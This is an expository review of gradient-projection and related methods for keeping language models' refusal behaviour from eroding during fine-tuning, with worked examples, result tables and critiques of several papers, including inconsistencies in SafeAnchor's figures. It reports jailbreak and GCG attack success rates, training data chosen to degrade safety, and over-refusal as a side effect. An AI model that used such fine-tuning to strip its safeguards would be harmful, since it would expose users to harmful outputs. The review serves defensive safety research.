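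$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. A step that lowers the loss on the new task also lowers the safety loss if the dot product is positive. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises the safety loss.

A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced for image classifiers, leaves the gradient alone unless there is a conflict. If there is one, it uses

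$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{g_{\text{safe}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}\; g_{\text{safe}} .$$

A model with only two weights might have a task gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a safety gradient of $(1, 3)$. Their dot product is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the dot product of the safety gradient with itself is 10. The corrected gradient is therefore $(2, -1) + 0.1 \times (1, 3) = (2.1, -0.7)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is $2.1 - 2.1 = 0$, so a small step no longer changes the safety loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would have lowered the task loss by about 0.05 and raised the safety loss by 0.01. The corrected step lowers the task loss by 0.049.

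The correction removes little of the progress on the task here because the two gradients were already nearly orthogonal. If the task gradient were $(-1, -2)$, almost the opposite of the safety gradient, the corrected gradient would be $(-0.3, 0.1)$ and only 2% of the progress would remain. In general, projection keeps a fraction $1 - \cos^2\omega$ of the progress, where $\omega$ is the angle between the gradients. It can therefore block learning from data whose gradient directly opposes the safety gradient, which a developer would want if the data are harmful.

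### What the classical methods store

Four projection methods from research on continual learning differ in what they store and in what they guarantee.

| Method | What it stores | What holds for a small step |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples from each old task | The loss on each old task's examples does not rise |
| A-GEM | Examples from all old tasks, pooled | The average loss on the pool does not rise |
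| OGD | Gradients of the model's old outputs | The outputs for the stored examples do not change |
| GPM | The main directions of each layer's inputs | The outputs for inputs along those directions do not change |

GEM (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) calculates a separate gradient $g_k$ for every old task and looks for the gradient $\tilde g$ closest to $g$ that satisfies $\langle\tilde g, g_k\rangle \ge 0$ for all of them. This requires solving a small optimisation problem whenever $g$ conflicts with an old task's gradient. A-GEM is much faster because it uses a single gradient from a random batch of stored examples, but one old task can then get worse while the average improves.

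This difference could matter for refusal. Suppose a buffer contains harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The gradient is $(1, 3)$ for the first group and $(1, -1)$ for the second. Their average is $(1, 1)$, which has a positive dot product with the task gradient $(2, -1)$, so A-GEM would leave the update unchanged even though the update raises the loss on the refusals. If the developer treated the two kinds of request as separate tasks, GEM would correct the task gradient to $(2.1, -0.7)$.

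Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients instead of examples and makes every new update orthogonal to all of them, so old outputs can neither worsen nor improve. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradient of the model's score for the correct answer, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples that the model already fits well. If a model refuses confidently, the loss gradient may therefore be a poor guide to which weight changes would undo the refusal.

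The stored gradients are computed at the end of the old task and are accurate only while the weights stay close to their values at that point. Farajtabar and colleagues found that the method worked less well with large learning rates. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting, but the proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which these gradients stay fixed during training.

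Storage is another obstacle. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that OGD's memory and computation grow with the number of stored gradients multiplied by the number of weights. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task for a tiny network. At two bytes per number, 200 gradients would take up 2.8 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, or 4 gigabytes if LoRA were used with 10 million trainable weights.

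Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, reduced the storage by using a property of network layers. If a layer receives the input $x$, the gradient for its weight matrix is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error passed back from later layers. The inputs therefore determine which directions the updates can take. After each task, gradient projection memory (GPM) runs a sample of examples through the network and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in each layer's inputs. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, it changes later gradients to

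$$\tilde\nabla_W = \nabla_W - \nabla_W M M^\top .$$

If an old input lies entirely within the stored directions, the layer's output for it stays the same regardless of step size. But GPM discards directions that account for little variation. Rare requests near the boundary of refusal may depend on those directions, so GPM could miss them for much the same reason that herding does.

The original experiments measured only task accuracy. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network in turn on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Final accuracy on the first version was 60.6% with plain training, 64.5% with EWC, 79.5% with OGD and 85.5% with A-GEM, compared with 93.2% when the network trained on all the data together. Alssum and colleagues later tried A-GEM on safety training in language models.

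### SafeGrad and harmful training data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, combined A-GEM's rule with a form of replay. At each step, their program calculates one gradient on the customer's data and another on a set of 100 safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects the customer's gradient as A-GEM would. It then adds the safety gradient:

$$g_{\text{final}} = \tilde g_{\text{task}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}} .$$

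Projection stops the task update from raising the safety loss, and the added term pushes that loss down. SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the starting model and those of the model in training. This is close to what DER does with logits, so SafeGrad should also preserve the starting model's faults. The KL divergence and its gradient are zero before fine-tuning begins, so there is nothing to project against until the model has drifted a little.

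In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of which taught it to classify the sentiment of sentences. Between 5% and 25% were harmful. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully, and its accuracy on the sentiment task. "Safety examples mixed in" is Bianchi and colleagues' method, a form of experience replay, with the same 100 examples. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on the safety data.

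| Share of harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Harmful answers, Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
| Harmful answers, safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Harmful answers, SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Task accuracy, plain fine-tuning | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
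| Task accuracy, SafeGrad | 93.7% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 93.9% |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data were harmful but failed as that share rose. SafeGrad kept harmful answers near 4% throughout and lowered accuracy by about half a point. It also worked on Llama-3-8B (2.9% harmful answers on average) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%). When the task was mathematics, SafeGrad reached 66.2% accuracy with 3.8% harmful answers, compared with 60.0% accuracy and 33.2% harmful answers for plain fine-tuning.

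It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to projection. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the task gradient and the safety gradient. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. Even at −0.16, projection would remove less than 3% of the progress on the customer's data in a typical step, though such small corrections could add up over many steps. The success could also come from the added safety gradient, which is a much stronger form of replay than the one in the comparison. With $\rho = 1$, the safety gradient has the same weight in every step as the gradient on the customer's data, whereas the replay in the comparison mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, or only 9% of the training data.

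The choice of safety loss mattered too. At 20% harmful data, SafeGrad gave harmful answers 11.7% of the time with ordinary cross-entropy on the stored answers, compared with 4.4% for the KL version. With only ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the rates were 31.5% and 4.6%. The main experiments don't test the KL term without the projection, so they don't show how much the projection contributes. The KL version used nearly four times as much memory and computing time as plain fine-tuning, and the cross-entropy version used twice as much.

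The actual training step can still conflict with safety even when the projected gradient does not, because Yi and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately after the projection. On its first step, AdamW would turn the corrected gradient $(2.1, -0.7)$ into roughly $(1, -1)$, whose dot product with the safety gradient $(1, 3)$ is −2.

With a cosine of 0.02, projection probably has little to correct when a customer's data are harmless. But Qi and colleagues, among many others, found that harmless data also weaken refusal. Individual batches may conflict with the safety gradient when the average does not, and the safety loss can rise because of its curvature even if the dot product is zero. SafeGrad's KL term might help in these cases, but its main experiments always included harmful data and did not measure over-refusal.

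### Protecting abilities from safety training

Projection can also work in the opposite direction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat general ability as the old task and safety as the new one. Their method, OGPSA, removes from each safety update the part that would affect general ability:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U(U^\top g_{\text{safe}}) .$$

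The columns of $U$ are orthogonal directions calculated from gradients on general data. Two directions were enough in the main experiments, one from about 200 helpful answers and one from about 200 examples about truthfulness. Unlike A-GEM, OGPSA removes the update's components along these directions whether they would harm or help the old abilities.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received extra safety training on 10,000 examples, first with supervised training and then with DPO. In the table, higher scores on the StrongReject and WildChat safety tests mean safer behaviour. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

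| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8% | 16.0% | 3.33% | 64.33% |
| Safety training | 95.5% | 65.8% | 0.53% | 51.94% |
| Safety training with 10,000 general examples | 73.2% | 35.2% | 3.49% | 56.93% |
| Safety training with OGPSA | 97.1% | 63.6% | 3.03% | 63.96% |

OGPSA restored most of the SimpleQA score and nearly all of the IFEval score, and the model remained about as safe as with ordinary safety training. Replaying general examples during safety training also preserved the SimpleQA score, but lost much of the safety gain. The trade-off was less favourable on Llama. OGPSA raised SimpleQA from 0.28% to 3.28% and IFEval from 43.25% to 57.67%, but safety scores fell from 59.4% to 45.8% on WildChat and from 99.9% to 94.5% on StrongReject.

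Sun and colleagues summarise the ten tests by averaging the percentage change in each score from the starting model. OGPSA raises this average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. The average exaggerates the effect of SimpleQA, because its score starts at 3.33% and a rise of a few points is a large percentage change. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement on Qwen, and without it there would be no improvement on Llama. The gain on IFEval is better evidence that projection preserved a useful ability.

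These experiments provide only indirect evidence about keeping a model safe, because safety was the task the model had just learned and nobody then fine-tuned it on a customer's data to see whether the safety behaviour lasted. They do suggest that safety updates and updates important for general ability overlap in a few directions, so removing the overlap need not prevent the model from learning either. The directions also change during training. Calculating them only once gave a SimpleQA score of 1.50% after DPO, no better than the 1.57% without projection, while recalculating them every five steps gave 3.35%.

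### Safe LoRA projects after training

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can still change the result. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, need no safety data and no further training, only the weights of the chat model and of the pretrained version it came from. For each weight matrix, they take the difference

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

as an estimate of the changes that made the model safe. If $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update, they calculate

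$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. They then compare the directions of $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces the original update with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise the update stays as it was. The difference $V$ also contains everything else the model learned in becoming a chat model, so it is at best a rough guide to safety.

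In one test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Replacing the updates to 7 of the 64 trained matrices cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summary score only from 50.7 to 49.8. The model had scored 34 before this training. When the training data contained only harmless summaries, replacing updates cut ASR from 9.7% to 3.9% and slightly raised the summary score. On Llama-3-8B, also after harmless training, it cut ASR only from 7.3% to 7.0% and lowered the summary score from 49.0 to 47.6. Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and they did not test for over-refusal.

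Although $C$ is called a projection, it multiplies different directions by different amounts, whereas a true projection would leave some directions intact and remove the rest. For a square matrix, the average multiplier equals the typical size of an entry in $V$. Chat and pretrained weights usually differ by far less than 1, so $C$ probably shrinks most of the update to almost nothing. Another of the team's results fits this explanation. After training on only 100 harmful examples, they replaced the updates to every matrix, and ASR fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, exactly the starting model's rate. General helpfulness scored 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the starting model. Deleting the updates would have given much the same result. Comparing Safe LoRA with deleting the updates to the same matrices could test whether the direction of $V$ matters.

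### Safe LoRA after a sequence of tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to the models they had fine-tuned on three tasks without replay. They averaged the results for $\tau = 0.5$ over three task orders.

| | Llama: ASR | Llama: OR-Bench-hard refused | Mistral: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% |
| Safe LoRA afterwards | 20.3% | 43.7% | 72.4% |

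On Llama, Safe LoRA cut harmful answers by almost half but quadrupled refusals of difficult harmless requests. Harmful answers moved 55% of the way back to their rate before fine-tuning, and these refusals moved 53%. This is what we would expect from partly undoing the fine-tuning, which brings back some of Llama's original caution along with its safety.

Mistral became slightly less safe at the same threshold. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado varied the threshold for one task order, ASR was 77.5% at 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3, 77.5% at 0.5 and 50.4% at 1.0. A threshold of 1.0 changes every matrix, and it brought ASR close to the starting model's 52.1%. The improvement may have come from undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning, including what the model had learned about the three tasks. The researchers did not measure task scores after applying Safe LoRA, so we don't know how much of that learning either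 model kept.

The procedure may also have put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on each new task without correcting the updates from earlier tasks, and applied Safe LoRA only afterwards. A developer could instead apply it after every task and train the corrected model on the next one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used the same threshold for both models, whereas Hsu and colleagues had found that Llama 3 needed changes to about 35% of its matrices and Llama 2 to 11%.

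### Separating harmless requests from refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to reduce over-refusal during safety training. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful requests point in similar directions and add up. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these gradients were also more similar to the gradients for refusing an alarming but harmless request than to those for answering it. Training on harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones, even when the training data contain correct responses to both.

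Their method, GOAL, begins by calculating a gradient for each harmful training example and finding the ten directions that account for most of the variation among them. They call the space that these directions span the refusal subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto it, GOAL changes only the gradients from alarming but harmless requests:

$$\tilde g = g - Pg .$$

GOAL uses the full gradients from harmful requests to train the model to refuse. When it trains the model to answer harmless requests, it keeps the updates out of the main refusal directions, which should prevent them from weakening refusals. GOAL also adds a loss that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart.

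The training set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sounded alarming. The next table shows the effects of the projection and the added loss separately. JailbreakBench is a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OR-Bench-hard answered | XSTest answered | JailbreakBench handled safely | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 80.0% | 96% | 46.8% |
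| Ordinary safety training | 66.0% | 89.8% | 96% | 47.0% |
| With projection only | 72.0% | 92.0% | 95% | 47.2% |
| With projection and added loss | 77.0% | 95.1% | 96% | 46.8% |

Ordinary training on the new examples produced most of the improvement on OR-Bench-hard, about 40 points. Projection added 6 points and the second loss another 5, with almost no change in safety or general ability. Projection had a larger effect on the two other models, raising the share of OR-Bench-hard requests answered from 58.1% to 66.0% on Gemma-7B and from 59.0% to 70.0% on Llama-2-13B, while JailbreakBench scores stayed the same. Some of the training requests came from OR-Bench-hard and XSTest, although the test used different ones. On OKTest, which was not in the training data, projection alone raised Llama-2-7B's answer rate from 92.3% to 94.0%, and the full method reached 97.0%.

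GOAL could make methods that return a model to its starting behaviour more useful. If Llama had refused fewer harmless requests before it learned the three tasks, Safe LoRA would have restored less over-refusal. However, Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on further tasks, so it is unknown whether the better balance between refusing and answering would last.

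## Does projection keep working as training goes on?

Projection ensures only that one small step leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and a direction that was harmless at the start may become harmful later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) argues that projection is therefore an unreliable defence. According to the paper, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually turns the updates towards the directions that safety depends on, even if the first update avoids them completely.

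### How a harmless first step can lead to damage

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero. Safety depends only on $y$, and the safety loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$. The fine-tuning loss is

$$L(x,y) = -x - cxy .$$

Its gradient is $(-1-cy,\,-cx)$, which equals $(-1, 0)$ at the start. The first step changes only $x$, so a projection that protects $y$ has nothing to remove. After a step of size $\eta$ the weights are $(\eta, 0)$ and the gradient is $(-1, -c\eta)$, so the next step also moves $y$. Let $t$ be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by their size. While $t$ is small, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $ct^2/2$, and the safety loss is about

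$$\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4 .$$

Doubling the training time makes the safety loss 16 times as large. With $\lambda = 100$ and $c = 1$, for example, it rises from 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.02 at $t = 0.2$.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a full network using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how fast the model's output probabilities on safety examples change as the weights move in each direction. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions, $g$ the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $\nabla g$ the matrix of its rates of change. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

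1. Safety depends on few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. The first update nearly avoids those directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates towards them, so $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

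Under these conditions, Springer and colleagues show that movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$ minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon t$ and another proportional to $t^3$. Safety loss grows with the square of this movement, so early in training the loss is at least a constant times $\gamma^2t^4$, which is their quartic law. In the two-weight example, $\gamma$ is $c\sqrt{\lambda}$ and the formula gives the same result as before.

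### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, without projection. If a developer removed the $y$ part of every update in the example, $y$ would stay at zero throughout the run and safety would not change. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss can degrade safety when a method relies on the first update being harmless, but not when it projects every update away from a fixed set of directions, as long as those remain the directions that affect safety.

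Projection can fail for a different reason, which is that the sensitive directions themselves may change. Suppose the safety loss is

$$S(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2\right)^2 ,$$

so that the safe weights lie along a curved valley. At the start the valley runs along $x$, and a fixed projection allows movement only in that direction. By the time $x$ has reached $X$, the valley has curved away and the safety loss is $\lambda k^2X^4/8$. Recalculating the protected direction keeps the model closer to the valley. If the developer divides the run into $m$ equal stretches and recalculates at the start of each, the final safety loss falls by a factor of $m^2$, so three stretches leave a ninth of the damage. This supports the advice of Springer and colleagues to keep updating the projection, although it depends on the curvature of the safety loss and their theorem depends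 on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

The proof of the quartic law also has a gap. Its last step subtracts an error term proportional to $t^3$ from a term proportional to $t^4$. The cubic term is larger when $t$ is small, so the result guarantees nothing. The curved valley shows that the gap matters. If $k = c$, the valley bends the same way as the training path, and the $t^4$ damage cancels out even though all three conditions hold. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate and requires the coupling $\gamma$ to be stronger than the rotation, but its proof also subtracts a cubic term.

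Springer and colleagues further assume that the starting model gives the desired answers with exactly the desired probabilities. Any change on the safety examples then counts as damage, even one that makes the model refuse more reliably. Real models start with faults, and training can reduce them, as when one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral models became safer while learning to complete code. The mathematics of Springer and colleagues therefore shows how damage can build up from a harmless start, but not that the damage is inevitable.

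### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether safety depends on few directions by computing gradients on 100 safe answers for each block of weights. The eigenvalues of the matrices built from these gradients fell steeply. Some concentration was certain, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but other groups found it too. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal lies in nearly the same subspace as the gradients from a whole batch, which would explain why one example can be enough to restore refusal. But these gradients might be alike only because refusals use similar words.

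The main experiment fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets. A language model graded their answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
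| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to do damage | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They compared these grades with an "overlap score", which measures how far the final weight change extends into the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the bad advice and harmful answers from the ordinary data, but it missed the Alpaca examples chosen to do damage. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Calculating it also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can't use it as a warning before training.

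None of this tests the quartic law, because the team did not track safety loss over time and considered $\gamma$ too computationally demanding to calculate. They also did not try any projection method. Harmfulness did not rise in two cases, when Llama was trained with LoRA on summaries and on mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable. A quartic curve rises slowly at first and then accelerates, whereas most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments came in the first few steps. The law could still hold within those steps, since it describes only the beginning of training.

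### Fixed protection can work on a single task

Other results suggest that the sensitive directions change slowly enough for a fixed set to be useful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared loss surfaces before and after fine-tuning Llama-3 8B Instruct. The surface changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. The paper plotted only a few directions, so the comparison could miss changes in other directions.

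*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed protection directly. Its method, WSR-Tune, finds the main directions of each layer's inputs on safety examples, much as GPM does for old tasks, and rewrites the layer's weights in coordinates aligned with those directions. It then freezes the 10% of coefficients with the largest safety gradients and trains the rest. Freezing a coefficient has the same effect as projecting every update away from one fixed direction.

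The tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat measured attack success rate (ASR) with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal). After training on mathematics problems, WSR-Tune had an average ASR of 6.9% and mathematics accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 20.8% and 41.2% for plain fine-tuning. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates gave an ASR of 9.2% and accuracy of 40.4%, so the new coordinates account for a small part of the reduction in ASR. WSR-Tune reduced ASR by a larger proportion on Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 10.0% to 1.4%, but only slightly on Gemma-2-9B, from 5.4% to 5.0%.

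Freezing 1% of the coefficients gave an ASR of 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. Safety may be concentrated in very few coefficients, but Kim and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each method, and a lower rate could explain some of the gain. They trained on one task at a time, so the results don't show whether freezing the same coefficients would preserve safety over a long sequence of tasks.

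### Damage in the late layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning causes the loss of refusal by disturbing *routing*, the step that turns the model's internal representation of a harmful request into a refusal. They think the representation itself stays in place, which is why they still found a refusal signal inside the fine-tuned model.

They used the Fisher matrix to locate the disturbance. Its largest eigenvalue in each block of weights, which they call sharpness, measures how much a small change to those weights could affect refusal in the worst case. Extra safety training lowered sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in many middle layers, but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward network, which processes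 each token separately. When they repeated the procedure with science questions in place of refusals, sharpness in the last layer rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Sharpness may partly reflect how confident the model is. Guo and colleagues estimated it from gradients on the correct answers, which shrink as the model assigns those answers higher probability. If the probability of a refusal word rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the slope of the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the squared slope, which enters the Fisher matrix, falls by a factor of 100. Lower sharpness after safety training and higher sharpness after refusal weakens could therefore result from how well the model refuses. This doesn't explain why the increase occurred only in the last layers, so the location of the increase is more informative than its size.

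However, the damage can happen without changes to the late feed-forward weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only the attention matrices, which control how tokens exchange information, and Llama still became much less safe. Changes to attention can alter what reaches the late layers even if those layers' feed-forward weights stay the same. A projection applied only to the late feed-forward blocks would not restrict these attention changes.

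In another experiment relevant to projection, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples. Training the original Llama chat model on them raised ASR from 6.2% to 52.7%, while training on a random 100 raised it to 76.2%. In the model with extra safety training on 10,000 examples, ASR reached 54.6% with the selected examples and 63.4% with random ones. A different way of choosing low-conflict examples gave 70.6% on that model, worse than random. Avoiding conflict at the start therefore prevented only part of the damage, as we would expect if later steps do harm that can't be seen in the first gradients.

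However, these training runs were harsh. Five passes through 100 examples at a batch size of 20 is only 25 updates, yet training on random examples lowered the original model's score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. Updates that large are well outside the range where a projection calculated from one gradient could be accurate.

If sharpness causes the problem, training towards flatter regions should help. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. The table shows ASR for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ASR was zero after extra safety training.

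| Harmless Alpaca examples | Plain, all weights | ASAM, all weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

Both ASAM and LoRA protected refusal less well after 5,000 training examples than after 100. These results show that gentler or flatter updates delay the damage. But neither method identifies safety directions, so we can't tell from them how long a targeted projection would keep working.

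### SafeAnchor updates its protection after each task

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, address the problem of changing directions in a sequence of tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, legal reasoning and code, with 5,000 examples per task. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate gradients of the LoRA weights on 500 safety examples, and find the directions that account for 90% of their variation. About eight directions per layer were enough.
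2. While training on a task, remove all or part of each update along those directions. If $V$ holds the directions for a layer, the corrected gradient is $\hat g = g - (1-\alpha)VV^\top g$. The number $\alpha$ is 0 in layers where safety is most sensitive, so those get full protection, and rises towards 1 elsewhere.
3. Add a penalty for changing the output probabilities on the safety examples, compared with the model as it stood before the current task.
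4. After the task, send the model 200 harmful requests as a probe. If it refuses fewer than 95% as often as the starting model did, train it for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data.
5. Recalculate the safety directions, merge them with the old ones, and continue with the next task.

The safety score is the average of the HarmBench refusal rate, the TruthfulQA score, and 100 minus the BBQ bias score, so higher is safer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The task score is the average over the three new tasks. This table shows what each part of the method contributed on Llama after training on all three tasks.

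| Version of the method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection in every layer | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection adjusted by layer | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With the penalty on output changes | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With replay after a failed probe (complete method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Complete method, directions never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection provided most of the protection. With fixed directions, it scored 36.5 points above plain LoRA, and updating the directions added another 5.1. Replay contributed little because the probe triggered it only three times in 15 task changes. Weakening the projection in some layers helped the model learn the tasks, as expected, but it also raised safety from 79.6 to 82.4 for no obvious reason.

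Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured how far the safety directions moved. The directions' average cosine similarity was between 0.87 and 0.91 from one task to the next, and 0.82 between the start and the end, an angle of about 35 degrees. Random directions would have a similarity close to zero. The safety directions do change, as Springer and colleagues argue, but slowly enough that the old ones remain a fair approximation.

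A later experiment added finance and science to the sequence. For comparison, the team either mixed 10% safety data into each task or used SafeGrad.

| Safety score on Llama (91.4 at the start) | After 1 task | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
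| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With SafeAnchor, the safety score fell by about two points per task, and the decline showed no sign of speeding up. This may be because its penalty compares the model with its state before the latest task, and so never pulls it back to the original. After three tasks, the task score was 61.4 with SafeAnchor, 60.9 with mixed-in safety data and 59.2 with SafeGrad. Results on Mistral were similar, with safety falling from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor, 63.8 with SafeGrad, 61.2 with mixing and 39.2 with plain LoRA. Task order made little difference on Llama, where SafeAnchor's final safety score was between 83.9 and 85.2 in all six orders.

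The team also tested the Llama models with the GCG attack, running its search for 20 steps instead of the usual 500. SafeAnchor's model still refused 78.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 49.3% for mixing. A full attack would probably succeed more often.

### Problems with SafeAnchor's figures

The starting score of 91.4 is surprisingly high. It is the average of three parts, so even with perfect refusal and no measured bias, Llama would need at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA. Meta reported 57.0% for this model when it released Llama 2, counting answers that were both truthful and informative. With that figure, the composite could not exceed 85.7, barely above SafeAnchor's score after three tasks. A test that counted evasive answers as truthful would give a higher number, but Guo, Wu and Yiu do not report the starting model's TruthfulQA score separately.

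The lowest scores are puzzling too. According to the appendix, plain LoRA declines more slowly in the last two tasks because its refusal rate is nearing a floor of about 20%. If refusal is at 20 and the composite is 24.9, the truthfulness and inverted bias scores must average about 27. That would mean training on harmless professional tasks had made the model very untruthful and very biased.

The replay threshold does not fit the results either. The method defines it as 95% of the starting model's refusal rate, but the appendix uses 95% of the composite score of 91.4, which is 86.83, and reports that every replay brought the model back above that level. If the probe measured the composite, every run should have finished the third task above 86.83, yet the average score was 85.2. The appendix may mix up the two measures. In the five-task experiment, the task scores are also identical after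 the first, second and third tasks, so they can't show how learning progressed.

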